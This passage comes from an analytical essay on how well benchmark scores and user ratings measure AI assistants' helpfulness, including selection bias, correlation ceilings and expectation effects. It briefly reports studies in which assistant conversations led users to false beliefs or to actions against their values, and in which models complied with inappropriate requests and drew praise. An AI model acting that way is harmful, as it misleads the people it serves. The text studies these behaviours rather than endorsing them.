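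Advice is the hardest case for trusting a user's rating. Good advice depends on the user's own values and situation, which is a reason to trust the rating, but users rate advice before they see its effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. They looked for conversations that might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't their own, or to actions against their values. In some, users asked for a complete script for a message to a partner. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general.

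Conversations with signs that users had actually acted against their values were rated well below average. In a separate sample, some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then written things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". By contrast, conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs were rated above average, probably because most of those users never noticed. The low ratings are partly a matter of definition, since the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs that users had acted against their values. They could also see regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. Users who regretted the advice a month later had probably already given it a thumbs up.

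Following up with users takes more effort but can measure what happened after the conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Yet the people who had discussed a problem reported no better well-being than the hobby group. A user's willingness to act on advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice will help.

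Ratings can also change with familiarity. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how useful, competent and close the model seemed to them more than its access to their personal information did. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which a model designed to seek a relationship with the user improved mood temporarily but brought no lasting gain in well-being.

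For advice, an evaluator should ask users how satisfied they are once after the conversation and again after they have had time to act. The later rating is also imperfect, since someone who took a sensible job that disappeared in a merger may regret good advice. But it includes information the user could not have had on the day, and only the later rating can show that advice the user was first happy with was a mistake.

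### The ceiling on agreement

Differences of taste limit how closely any benchmark score can agree with users' ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = overall average + answer + match + noise

The answer part of a rating is how much better or worse people in general find this answer than the average one. The match part is how much more or less this particular user likes it than people in general do. The noise part covers mood, slips and anything else that would change if the user rated the same answer again. Suppose the answer part accounts for 20% of the variance in ratings, the match part for 50% and the noise part for 30%, and that the three are unrelated.

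Most benchmark scores are user-blind, meaning that an answer gets the same mark whoever asked. Such a score can't track the match, so the best it can do is to equal the answer part exactly. If the total variance is 1, the covariance between the score and the rating is then 0.2, and their standard deviations are √0.2 and 1. The correlation is

0.2 / (√0.2 × 1) = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

A perfect user-blind judge would therefore look mediocre. A score that also perfectly reflected each user's taste could reach a correlation of √(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.84, with only noise keeping it below 1.

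Averaging several users' ratings raises the highest correlation a user-blind score can reach. When n randomly chosen users rate the same answer, differences in how well it matches each user partly cancel out, as does the noise in their ratings. The variance of their average rating is 0.2 + 0.8/n, so the highest possible correlation with that average is √(0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/n)).

| Users averaged for each answer | Highest correlation for a user-blind score |
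|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

This only works if the users are a random sample. If all twenty are students with similar tastes, their matches won't cancel out, and the average will reflect what students like.

An evaluator can estimate the shares from repeated ratings. When two different users rate the same answers, their ratings have only the answer part in common, so in this example they would correlate at 0.2. When one user rates the same answers twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first ratings, the two sets also have the match in common and would correlate at 0.7. The two ceilings, 0.45 and 0.84, are the square roots of these correlations. An evaluator needs repeat ratings by the same user to separate taste from noise.

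The example assumes that all users are equally generous. With real data, the evaluator can first subtract each user's average rating, provided that everyone has rated a similar range of answers. Alternatively, the formula in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separates the variance due to raters' overall generosity from the variance due to the thing rated, the interaction between rater and thing rated, and error.

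### Correcting for unreliable measures

The same reasoning gives a general correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Treat each measure as a true part plus an error, and call the true part's share of the variance its reliability. Errors that are unrelated to anything else add nothing to the covariance between two measures, but they do increase the standard deviations by which one divides to get a correlation. The standard deviation of each true part is the observed one multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so

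observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of rating)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. Suppose an LLM judge's marks correlate at 0.30 with single user ratings and have a reliability of 0.8, because the judge sometimes gives a different mark when rerun. If the evaluator treats differences in users' taste as error, the reliability of a single rating is 0.2 and the corrected correlation is 0.30/√(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.75. If the evaluator treats taste as part of what the score should measure, the rating's reliability is 0.7 and the corrected correlation is only 0.40.

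Both calculations are right. The 0.75 estimates how well the marks follow an answer's general appeal, while the 0.40 estimates how well they follow each user's own liking. A developer who reports a corrected correlation should say what counted as error and give the uncorrected figure too, since the correction doesn't improve the answers users receive. It also doesn't remove a bias that the judge and users share, such as a preference for long answers.

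The average rating from k users has a reliability of k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R), where R is the reliability of one user's rating. With R = 0.2 and k = 20, the reliability is 0.83, and its square root is the 0.91 in the table.

Ceilings also matter when comparing intents. If the answer accounted for 60% of the variance in ratings of factual answers, a perfect user-blind score could reach a correlation of 0.77 with those ratings, but only 0.45 with ratings of advice, using the shares above. A developer who saw those two correlations might try to improve the judge's handling of advice even though it was already as good as a user-blind judge's can be.

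HelpBench may show a milder version of this. It has separate factual criteria for each question and one set of delivery criteria, such as tone, simplicity and relevance, for all questions. Under one factual criterion, an answer about hiding one's use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, gets five points for saying that a full list of Tor's hidden entry points is hard to obtain. An automatic rater's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 on factual criteria, 0.78 on delivery criteria and 0.85 overall.

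Meiklejohn and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the subjectivity of the delivery criteria, which both the experts and the model may have applied inconsistently. If the experts' own delivery scores had a reliability of 0.65, the highest possible correlation would be 0.81, and 0.78 would be close to that limit. If their reliability were 0.95, the model would have considerable room to improve. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion, so their scores don't show how closely two experts would have agreed independently. The study also compares the model only with experts, and Meiklejohn and colleagues note that other people may find a different tone or structure helpful.

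### What averaging hides

Averaging can make agreement look better, as with the voice assistants that Gan and colleagues studied. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people answered eight questions about online comments, such as how insulting or respectful each was. Their agreement with one another on single questions ranged from 0.54 to 0.81, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the researchers combined the answers into one score per comment, the scores from people and from LLMs correlated at 0.92 across 5,990 comments. Combining more material helps even with few raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that essay scores became more reliable as students wrote on more tasks, whether people or models did the marking.

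None of this makes people agree more. In the example with shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, a score that correlates at 0.91 with the average of twenty users still correlates at only 0.45 with any one of them. If two answers differ in general appeal by one standard deviation of the answer part, and tastes follow a normal distribution, about a third of users would prefer the less popular answer, even with all noise removed. A reader who sees only the average ratings, such as 3.9 and 3.5, can't tell how many users prefer the lower-rated answer.

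The same may be true of whole models. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then correlated each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess. The paper concludes that overall rankings are actively misleading for most users.

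That conclusion is too strong, because much of the apparent disagreement could come from having so few votes. The data cover 20 models, and these users submitted 59 different requests on average, or about six comparisons per model. A model that a user prefers 60% of the time will still fail to win a majority of six votes 46% of the time. By the correction for unreliability, if personal rankings had a reliability of 0.2, users who agreed completely with the overall ranking would show an average correlation of only about 0.45 with it. The significance tests compared the results with zero, but it would be more useful to compare them with what full agreement would produce from so few votes.

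Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the methods themselves. Elo starts every model at 1,000 and, after each vote, moves both models' ratings by up to 32 points, in proportion to how surprising the result was. A model that wins its only two comparisons against opponents rated 1,000 reaches about 1,031, while one that wins nine and then loses one reaches about 1,100. Bradley–Terry can't fit a finite strength to a model that has never lost, so unless the software sets a limit, two lucky wins can put that model above one with nine wins out of ten. This can greatly reorder a ranking based on 59 votes, though it hardly ever matters with thousands.

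Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, and that Elo smooths each user's ratings towards the overall ranking. But each personal Elo rating uses only that user's votes and starts all models level, so there is no overall ranking to smooth towards. The 0.43 is better read as a sign that users share some preferences. Real disagreement and noise keep it below 1, but how much each contributes is unknown. Splitting each user's votes in half and correlating the two rankings would help show how much is noise.

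HUMAINE gives firmer evidence of disagreement because it pools people into groups, each with at least 1,848 comparisons. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Sampling error is unlikely to explain all of the difference by age, since the shifts by ethnicity and politics were smaller. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

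### Scores that take the user into account

In the worked example, a score that accounts for the user's taste could in principle approach 0.84, but only if the information about taste is right. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports for scientists, described in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. The tool infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes the report.

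The first test of the tool used invented users, each with a profile made up of real papers. An LLM judge that was given the profile preferred the tailored proposals to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But when five real users tried an early version, they approved roughly 60% of each kind. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but a gap of that size suggests that the judge was checking whether a proposal resembled the profile rather than whether the user wanted it.

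The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the tool with their own papers and questions. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. The researchers analyzed the rest and found nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed. Some profiles overstated how widely a claim applied to the user's work, and some proposals were so narrow that they would have left out useful material. Participants' most frequent complaint about the reports was that they lacked detail. Four LLM judges, given examples and a definition of each fault, predicted satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer.

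This does not prove that no automatic score can capture taste. The judges were general-purpose models without special training, and the ratings came from people in one profession using one tool. Still, a developer who claims that a personalised score follows users' tastes needs ratings from those users, because invented users have no real satisfaction to compare with the score.

### Choosing a remedy

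Evaluators can account for differences in taste by reporting results separately, asking users for their criteria, making personal rankings, or reporting the spread of ratings. These methods solve different problems, and some take far more work than others.

Reporting by intent takes little work, but unlike HelpBench's division of criteria, it doesn't separate facts from taste within a single answer. In HelpBench's tests, Qwen 3 and GLM 4.6 both met 83% of the criteria for including correct and useful information, but Qwen 3 showed 86% of the listed faults in delivery and GLM 4.6 only 36%. A single score for "advice" would leave a developer unsure whether to correct the content of Qwen 3's answers or their delivery. The factual part should have its own check that doesn't depend on satisfaction, however the rest is scored.

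Users can also write criteria before they see an answer, such as "vegan, under half an hour, no mushrooms". This turns some of their taste into requirements that a judge can check without a history of earlier votes. But people don't always know what they want in advance. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, users could edit their profile and choose how to tailor each report, and many were still dissatisfied with the result. One early participant said the profile captured "exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed", which a list of criteria leaves out. An answer can meet every criterion and still deserve two stars, so evaluators should collect a rating as well.

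Personal rankings are closest to what someone choosing a model wants to know, but they need far more votes than most people will give. Gârbacea and colleagues propose rankings for types of user, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language. They predicted personal rankings from the topics and style of a user's requests. Compared with using the average ranking for everyone, this reduced error by 35% for Elo rankings and 12% for Bradley–Terry rankings. They chose the design of their prediction models using results from the same 18 users on whom they measured these gains, so the real gains are probably smaller. Rankings by group are a reasonable compromise if the groups differ in their preferences, as age groups did in HUMAINE. HUMAINE's statistical method starts from the overall ranking and adjusts it for each group only as far as the votes justify, which limits errors from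 sparse data.

The spread of ratings is easy to report once several people have rated the same answers. Alongside an average of 3.5, a developer can give the standard deviation or the share of users who gave 1 or 2. This distinguishes an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the users love and half dislike, but it doesn't identify which users like the answer. The spread also includes noise as well as differences in taste. In the worked example, 80% of the variance in ratings lies outside the answer part, and only 50% is real disagreement.

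A team with a small budget should probably start by having about twenty users rate each of a few dozen answers, then asking some of them to rate the same answers again a week later. If different users largely agree, a benchmark that ignores differences between users is enough, and personal rankings aren't worth their cost. If users disagree with each other but repeat their own ratings, the team can collect criteria or look for groups with similar tastes. If users often contradict their own earlier ratings, no score can predict those ratings well, and the team should improve how it collects them before it changes the benchmark.

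## Collecting ratings and allowing for users who give none

Someone who gets a disappointing suggestion for a TV series might say so in a survey a month later, give two stars at the end of the chat, click thumbs down, explain the problem to an interviewer, or rephrase the request. Evaluators have used all five kinds of response to measure satisfaction, though they reflect different things and come from different people. Most users never rate anything, and the ratings from those who do can make the worse of two models look better.

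### What each instrument measures

| Instrument | What it refers to | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about past use | Months of use, often of several services | Weeks or months later | Which answer or model was at fault, and people who have stopped using the service |
| Rating after each answer or task | One answer or one session | Within minutes | What happens when the user acts on the answer |
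| Thumbs in the product | Usually one answer | Within seconds, if at all | Nearly everyone who doesn't click |
| Interview | Whatever the user and interviewer discuss | Any time, ideally straight after use | People who won't spare the time |
| Behaviour, such as rewording a request | The user's next action | Immediately | The reason for the action |

In a survey about past use, such as the one behind Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.95, a single rating may sum up dozens of conversations, and nobody knows whether it reflects the typical conversation, the worst one or the most recent. Users may also misremember simple facts, such as how often they gave feedback. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of those who had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 53% said they did so about half the times they used ChatGPT or more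 often. Cooper and Zafiroglu had no access to OpenAI's records to check this, and they warn that reported behavior may differ from actual behavior.

Asking straight after use avoids most of the memory problem, but the evaluator still has to choose whether users rate single answers or whole sessions. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 6,474 answers that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, gifts, recipes or courses of study. They point out that a few answers may decide how a user feels about a whole session, and a session rating can't show which ones. Ratings of single answers can miss a failure of the session as a whole, since a user can give every step of a travel plan a 4 and still not end up with a trip they want to take.

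Frequent requests for ratings also interrupt users. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that such requests can lower satisfaction. In the paper's own study, paid workers had to rate each answer before asking another question. That rule gets a rating from everyone, but few people would tolerate it in a product.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't interrupt users, but few people use them. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 1% to 3% of users, and *UXBench* (2026) found thumbs ratings extremely sparse in 400,000 exchanges from an assistant's logs. Users who give no rating aren't necessarily content. For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they did when a conversation went wrong. A common first step was to reword the request. Others started a new chat, tried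 another model or corrected the answer themselves, and one explained, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting". Some knew what was wrong but couldn't put it into words. Several of the inexperienced users didn't know that they could give feedback. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, this was also the most common reason among the 78 people who had never given feedback.

### When stars and interviews disagree

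Interviews let users explain what a rating leaves out, but skilled interviewers are expensive. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built CLUE, a system in which GPT-4o interviews people right after a chat. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant chatted for 10 to 15 minutes, on any topic, with one of six models chosen at random. The interviewer, which could see the chat, asked participants how well the model had understood them and met their needs, whether it seemed credible, what they thought of it in general and what could be better. It also asked for a rating from 1 to 5. An LLM later scored the answers, except those about improvements, as 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good).

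Across 1,206 usable sessions, the average rating was 4.58 out of 5, while general impressions averaged only 1.97 out of 3. The ratings correlated only weakly with the interview scores from the same users. The models also ranked differently on ratings than on general impressions. Llama had the highest average rating, 4.71, but the second-lowest score for general impressions, 1.80. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rating, 4.38, and the second-highest general score, 2.06. The correlation between the two measures was about −0.3, but with only six models that could easily be chance.

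Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that people are lenient when asked for a number and that interviews bring out their actual opinions. This is plausible, but measurement problems could explain part of the gap. When most people give a 5, the ratings can't distinguish satisfied users from very satisfied ones, which limits how well they can correlate with any other measure. The interview scores, which an LLM assigned, were also imprecise. When people scored some of the same answers by hand, their scores correlated with the LLM's at 0.66 to 0.83, depending on the question. And the two scales differ, because only the LLM was told that a 2 means "mediocre". A participant who called the chat "fine" might get a 2 from the LLM and still sincerely give the model five stars.

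Whatever the cause, a benchmark could agree with the star ratings but not with the interviews, or the reverse, so a developer should choose between them before seeing any correlations. Interviews are better for finding out what to fix. CLUE's participants complained about wordy answers and asked for pictures and up-to-date information, which a star rating alone would not reveal. Neither measure did much to rank the models, since most of the average ratings were within 0.2 of one another and Liu, Wang and colleagues say the interview scores were too insensitive to separate the models.

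### Reading satisfaction from behaviour

Behaviour is the only one of these measures that covers users who never answer a question. *TRACE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed conversations with AI agents, looks for users who reword or repeat a question, sound frustrated or abruptly change the subject. It gives most weight to signals it classes as explicit, including a thumbs down and a sudden end to the session. But someone who asks how long a file will take to transfer may also leave suddenly because the answer was right.

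Users comment on answers in their next message far more often than they click a rating button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models, and found that the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer in 30 of them. Praise was rare in the conversations they read. But their broad definition of negative feedback includes requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which might come from someone who was happy with the plot. Praise can also mislead, because some users praised models that had complied with inappropriate requests.

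Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite a much lower figure, from an automatic search that found feedback in 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Part of the difference is probably feedback that automatic searches miss. When Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini check every message after the first, it found about 36% of the feedback that people had marked.

Even a clear correction may be weak evidence of how good the answer was for anyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to judge whether each piece of critical feedback in real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would. The rest included preferences the user had not mentioned at first, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe.

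The most direct test compares users' messages with what the same users reported. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify the user messages that followed those answers, mainly from the text of the messages themselves. The score was roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a marked answer, averaged over strict and lenient cut-offs. Flagging at random would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best methods about 33%. With BERT-small, a much smaller model, the user's reply alone (33.1%) was hardly more informative than the assistant's answer alone (32.0%). Giving GPT-5.1 both the answer and the reply lowered its score to about 20%. Saito and colleagues suggest that it mistook ordinary changes of topic for dissatisfaction.

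Mouse movements may help estimate the satisfaction of users who give no ratings. Chang and colleagues used mouse and eye movements to predict which of two answers a user would prefer. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone and 50% for guessing. However, they predicted preferences, not satisfaction ratings.

Signals that are poor guides to single messages can still be useful in bulk. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) compared messages that ask for information or advice with messages that ask ChatGPT to produce something. According to a passage quoted by National Review, both an automatic satisfaction classifier and direct user feedback rated the "asking" messages higher. Again, the comparison is between user intents rather than between models.

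### How silence can reverse a ranking

Selection bias is error that arises because users who leave ratings differ from those who don't. Suppose models A and B each have 10,000 conversations, and A satisfies 80% of its users while B satisfies 85%. For both models, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs up. Among dissatisfied users, 5% of A's and 10% of B's click thumbs down.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
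| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 85 |
| Thumbs down | 100 | 150 |
| Share of thumbs that are positive | 44% | 36% |

B is the better model, but its thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings are worse. This might be simply because the rating button is more visible beside B's answers, if the added visibility prompts only annoyed users to rate more often.

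Odds make it easier to see when this will happen. A has four satisfied users for each dissatisfied one, so its true odds are 4. If dissatisfied users are k times as likely to click as satisfied ones, then

odds among the thumbs = true odds / k

For A, this gives odds of 4/5, or 0.8, which means 44% positive. B's true odds are about 5.67, and dividing by 10 gives 0.57, or 36%. If k were 5 for both models, B's thumbs would be 53% positive and the order would be right, though both percentages would still be far too low. A bias that is equal for every model therefore distorts the percentages but not the ranking. But a small difference in bias can reverse the order. B would look worse than A if just over 7% of B's dissatisfied users clicked, compared with 5% of A's.

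Collecting more data won't correct the estimate of 44%. With ten times as many conversations, A would have 1,800 thumbs instead of 180, and the margin of error would shrink from about 7 points to 2, but the estimate would still be wrong by the same amount.

One can't detect this from the counts alone. A model that satisfied only 20% of its users would also get 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down if 4% of satisfied users and 1.25% of dissatisfied users clicked. This reverses the earlier pattern of clicking, but it isn't far-fetched, since many of the people Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed dealt with bad answers by starting again without giving feedback. Without knowing anything about the users who gave no rating, one can say only that A satisfies between 0.8% and 99% of its users.

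### Reweighting by topic

Part of the bias comes from topics. If people who ask for help with code rate often and are hard to please, code will count for too much in the average. Post-stratification corrects for this in three steps:

1. Sort all conversations, rated or not, into topics.
2. Within each topic, calculate the share of thumbs that are positive.
3. Multiply each share by the topic's share of all conversations, then add the results.

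Suppose that code makes up 20% of a service's 10,000 conversations, writing 30% and facts 50%. The last two columns of the table show the thumbs that would result from two patterns of clicking. In the first, users click in 10% of conversations about code, 2% about writing and 1% about facts, whether or not they are satisfied. In the second, satisfied users click in 5%, 1% and 1% of these conversations, and dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click in every topic.

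| | Users truly satisfied | Positive thumbs, equal clicking | Positive thumbs, dissatisfied users click more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 260 (23%) |
| Writing | 80% | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 54 (44%) |
| Facts | 90% | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |
| All thumbs together | 81% | 213 of 310 (69%) | 129 of 384 (34%) |
| After reweighting | | 81% | 50% |

If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, the overall figure is skewed only because code supplies two thirds of the thumbs but a fifth of the conversations. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations recovers the true figure exactly: 0.2 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 81%. If dissatisfied users click more, the satisfied share within each topic is too low, and reweighting doesn't correct that.

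The method therefore assumes that, within a topic, whether people give a rating does not depend on how satisfied they are. This assumption fails whenever annoyance prompts people to rate. Narrower topics help if they separate people who rate for different reasons, such as those who want a quick definition and those trying to recover a lost file. Researchers can sort the conversations into narrower topics and check whether the estimate changes. A large change suggests that the assumption was wrong for the broader topics, but a stable estimate is only weak evidence that it holds, because dissatisfied users may be five times as likely to rate in every topic, however narrow.

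Researchers can reweight people in the same way. For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues adjusted their participants' votes to match US and UK census data, so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the population. Participants voted as part of a paid task, so they didn't vote only when something had annoyed them. The adjustment still assumes that, for example, a 60-year-old who takes paid studies votes like other people of that age. A developer would also need different weights, because a product's users rarely match the general population.

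### A test with simulated clicks

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested such corrections on simulated users whose true satisfaction rate they knew. They started with 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored models' answers from 1 to 10, and treated a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user. A program sorted the requests into 18 topics, and the researchers dropped the nearly half that fit none. They then simulated which of the remaining 10,232 answers would receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the main setting, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to give a rating as satisfied ones, depending on the topic.

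The true share of satisfied users was 62.5%, but only 26.2% of the thumbs were positive. Reweighting by topic raised the estimate to 36.4%, still 26 points too low. Morandi and Viswanathan also tried statistical models in which satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates. These models need a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which click rates are plausible. All the versions with weak priors, including plain reweighting, missed by 22 to 33 points. For each topic, they had two useful counts, thumbs up and thumbs down, to estimate three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the two click rates.

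The version that did best used a prior based on rough knowledge of the click rates, centred on 7% of satisfied users clicking and dissatisfied users being 2.5 times as likely to click. It estimated 54.8%, about 8 points too low. The table shows each method's error in percentage points as the simulated bias grew.

| Dissatisfied users' likelihood of clicking, relative to satisfied users | Thumbs alone | Reweighted by topic | With prior knowledge of click rates |
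|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

Morandi and Viswanathan's abstract reports an error of 4 to 13 points for the best version and 25 to 43 points for the thumbs ratings alone. The 25 is probably a misprint for 2.5, the figure in their detailed results for when both groups are equally likely to click. In that case, using prior knowledge made the estimate worse because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

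The prior also had an advantage that a company would lack, because its 7% is the midpoint of the range, 2% to 12%, from which the simulation drew satisfied users' click rates. A company's dashboard shows how many conversations end in a thumbs up, but not how many satisfied users click. To estimate satisfied users' click rate, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of users are satisfied. For model A, with 80 thumbs up and 100 down, this would suggest that 1.6% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are 1.25 times as likely to. The true figures are 1% and 5 times. If the company treated the suggested rates as exact and used them to calculate the share of satisfied users, it would get back the 50% it had assumed.

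Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their priors are deliberately wide and that the shortcut is harmless as long as true satisfaction is between 30% and 70%. They call this range wider than is reasonable for any commercial product, but Model A falls outside it, and so does a real deployment they cite, whose estimated true quality is 83%.

The best version's 95% interval contained the true share in all 50 repeated simulations, but it was typically about 40 points wide. An estimate that imprecise can show that a figure of 26% is probably far too low, but it can't distinguish a model that satisfies 80% of users from one that satisfies 85%.

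### What to record and report

Anyone who uses ratings to validate a benchmark should record the following, separately for each model:

- The response rate, with the number of people asked and the number who answered. If 90% answer and 80% of them are satisfied, the true share must lie between 72% and 82%, even if the silent users are all dissatisfied or all satisfied. At a response rate of 2%, the same 80% rules out almost nothing.
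- The exact wording, the labels on the scale and the cut-off for "satisfied". Wang, Guo and colleagues count a 3 out of 5 as dissatisfied, and another team could reasonably call it neutral.
- The timing, including what triggers the question. A form that appears only when a user closes a finished task will miss everyone who gave up halfway.
- Who was asked, how they were recruited and paid, and whose answers were removed. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that they paid US workers $4 to $6, that an automatic filter cut 1,989 sessions to 1,206, and that about two thirds of participants had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification.
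- How raters differ from non-raters in anything the logs show, such as topic, language, length of conversation and frequency of use. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs.

Logs don't record whether silent users were satisfied, so the most useful addition is to ask some of them. If model A's developer contacted 200 randomly chosen users who hadn't clicked and all of them replied, about 160 would say they were satisfied. Silent users account for 98% of A's conversations, so weighting the two groups by their share of conversations gives an estimate of 79%, with a margin of about 6 points, compared with 44% from the thumbs alone. Some people will ignore the follow-up too, and the developer should report how many. Comparing A with B takes more replies, about 900 for each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between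 80% and 85%.

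## How expectations change the ratings users give

Users' ratings depend partly on what they expected. Someone who has heard that an assistant is brilliant may be disappointed with an answer that would delight someone who expected little. Anyone comparing benchmark scores with satisfaction ratings therefore needs to know what users had heard about each model.

### Satisfaction as a gap

The standard theory here is expectation confirmation. The marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out a version of it in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), using a field study of flu vaccination. In his model, satisfaction depends on what people expected and on the gap between that and what they experienced. A simple form is

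rating = a + b × expectation + c × (experience − expectation)

which is the same as

rating = a + c × experience + (b − c) × expectation

Each extra point a user expects from an answer adds b stars to the rating, but it also takes away c stars because the answer compares less well with what the user expected. If c is larger than b, high expectations lower the rating, which is called contrast. If b is larger, they raise it, which is called assimilation. Suppose two users both experience an answer as a 6 out of 10, but one expected a 5 and the other an 8. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the user who expected an 8 gives a rating 0.9 stars lower, since 3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.9. With the two values swapped, that user's rating is 0.9 stars higher.

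Experiments have found that high expectations can either raise or lower ratings. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told people that a travel-planning bot was modelled on, for example, a toddler or a trained professional. Hired workers typed all the replies without knowing which description the participant had read. Before the chat, people whose description suggested low competence expected a usability of 2.41 out of 5, while those whose description suggested high competence expected 3.10. Afterwards, the low-competence group rated it higher, at 4.02 compared with 3.58.

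*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Participants chose between two versions of a fictional assistant, one labeled with five stars for performance and the other with three, although both ran on GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw energy labels, those who picked the three-star version reported a median satisfaction of 5.33, compared with 6.00 for those who picked the five-star version. Because participants chose their own version, the difference may partly reflect the kind of person who gives up performance to save energy.

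The size of the gap between expectation and experience may help explain why the results differ. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal (2014), in *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research*, tested six theories on 1,113 people. The best fit came from a theory that combines the two effects, in which people overlook small gaps but exaggerate large ones. The gap between a toddler and a competent adult is large, while one short chat may give users little reason to doubt a star rating.

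### An experiment with misleading descriptions

Morabito and colleagues (2026) varied the model and its description separately. They gave each of 162 people in the US one of six models, three GPT and three Claude. Each participant first saw a landing page that described the model's capability accurately, overstated it or understated it, with 54 people in each group.

Participants then used the model for three tasks, always in the same order. They tried to reproduce a target image, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and, in the most open-ended task, turned sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. Before and after the tasks, they rated how useful, easy to use, and intelligent the assistant seemed. These ratings don't measure satisfaction directly, though product surveys often ask similar questions.

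Before using the system, people who had seen a page that oversold it rated its usefulness and ease 0.43 standard deviations higher, and its intelligence 0.66 higher, than people who had seen a page that undersold it. Most of the difference in intelligence ratings came from underselling. Compared with an accurate page, the one that undersold the system lowered the rating by 0.53 standard deviations, while the one that oversold it raised the rating by only 0.12, which could be due to chance. After the tasks, the gap between the oversold and undersold groups had narrowed but not closed.

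That last result is harder to interpret because the two groups mostly used different models. A study can't oversell the best model or undersell the worst, so two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. The oversold group still gave higher ratings, but the gap may have narrowed partly because people noticed the real difference in quality.

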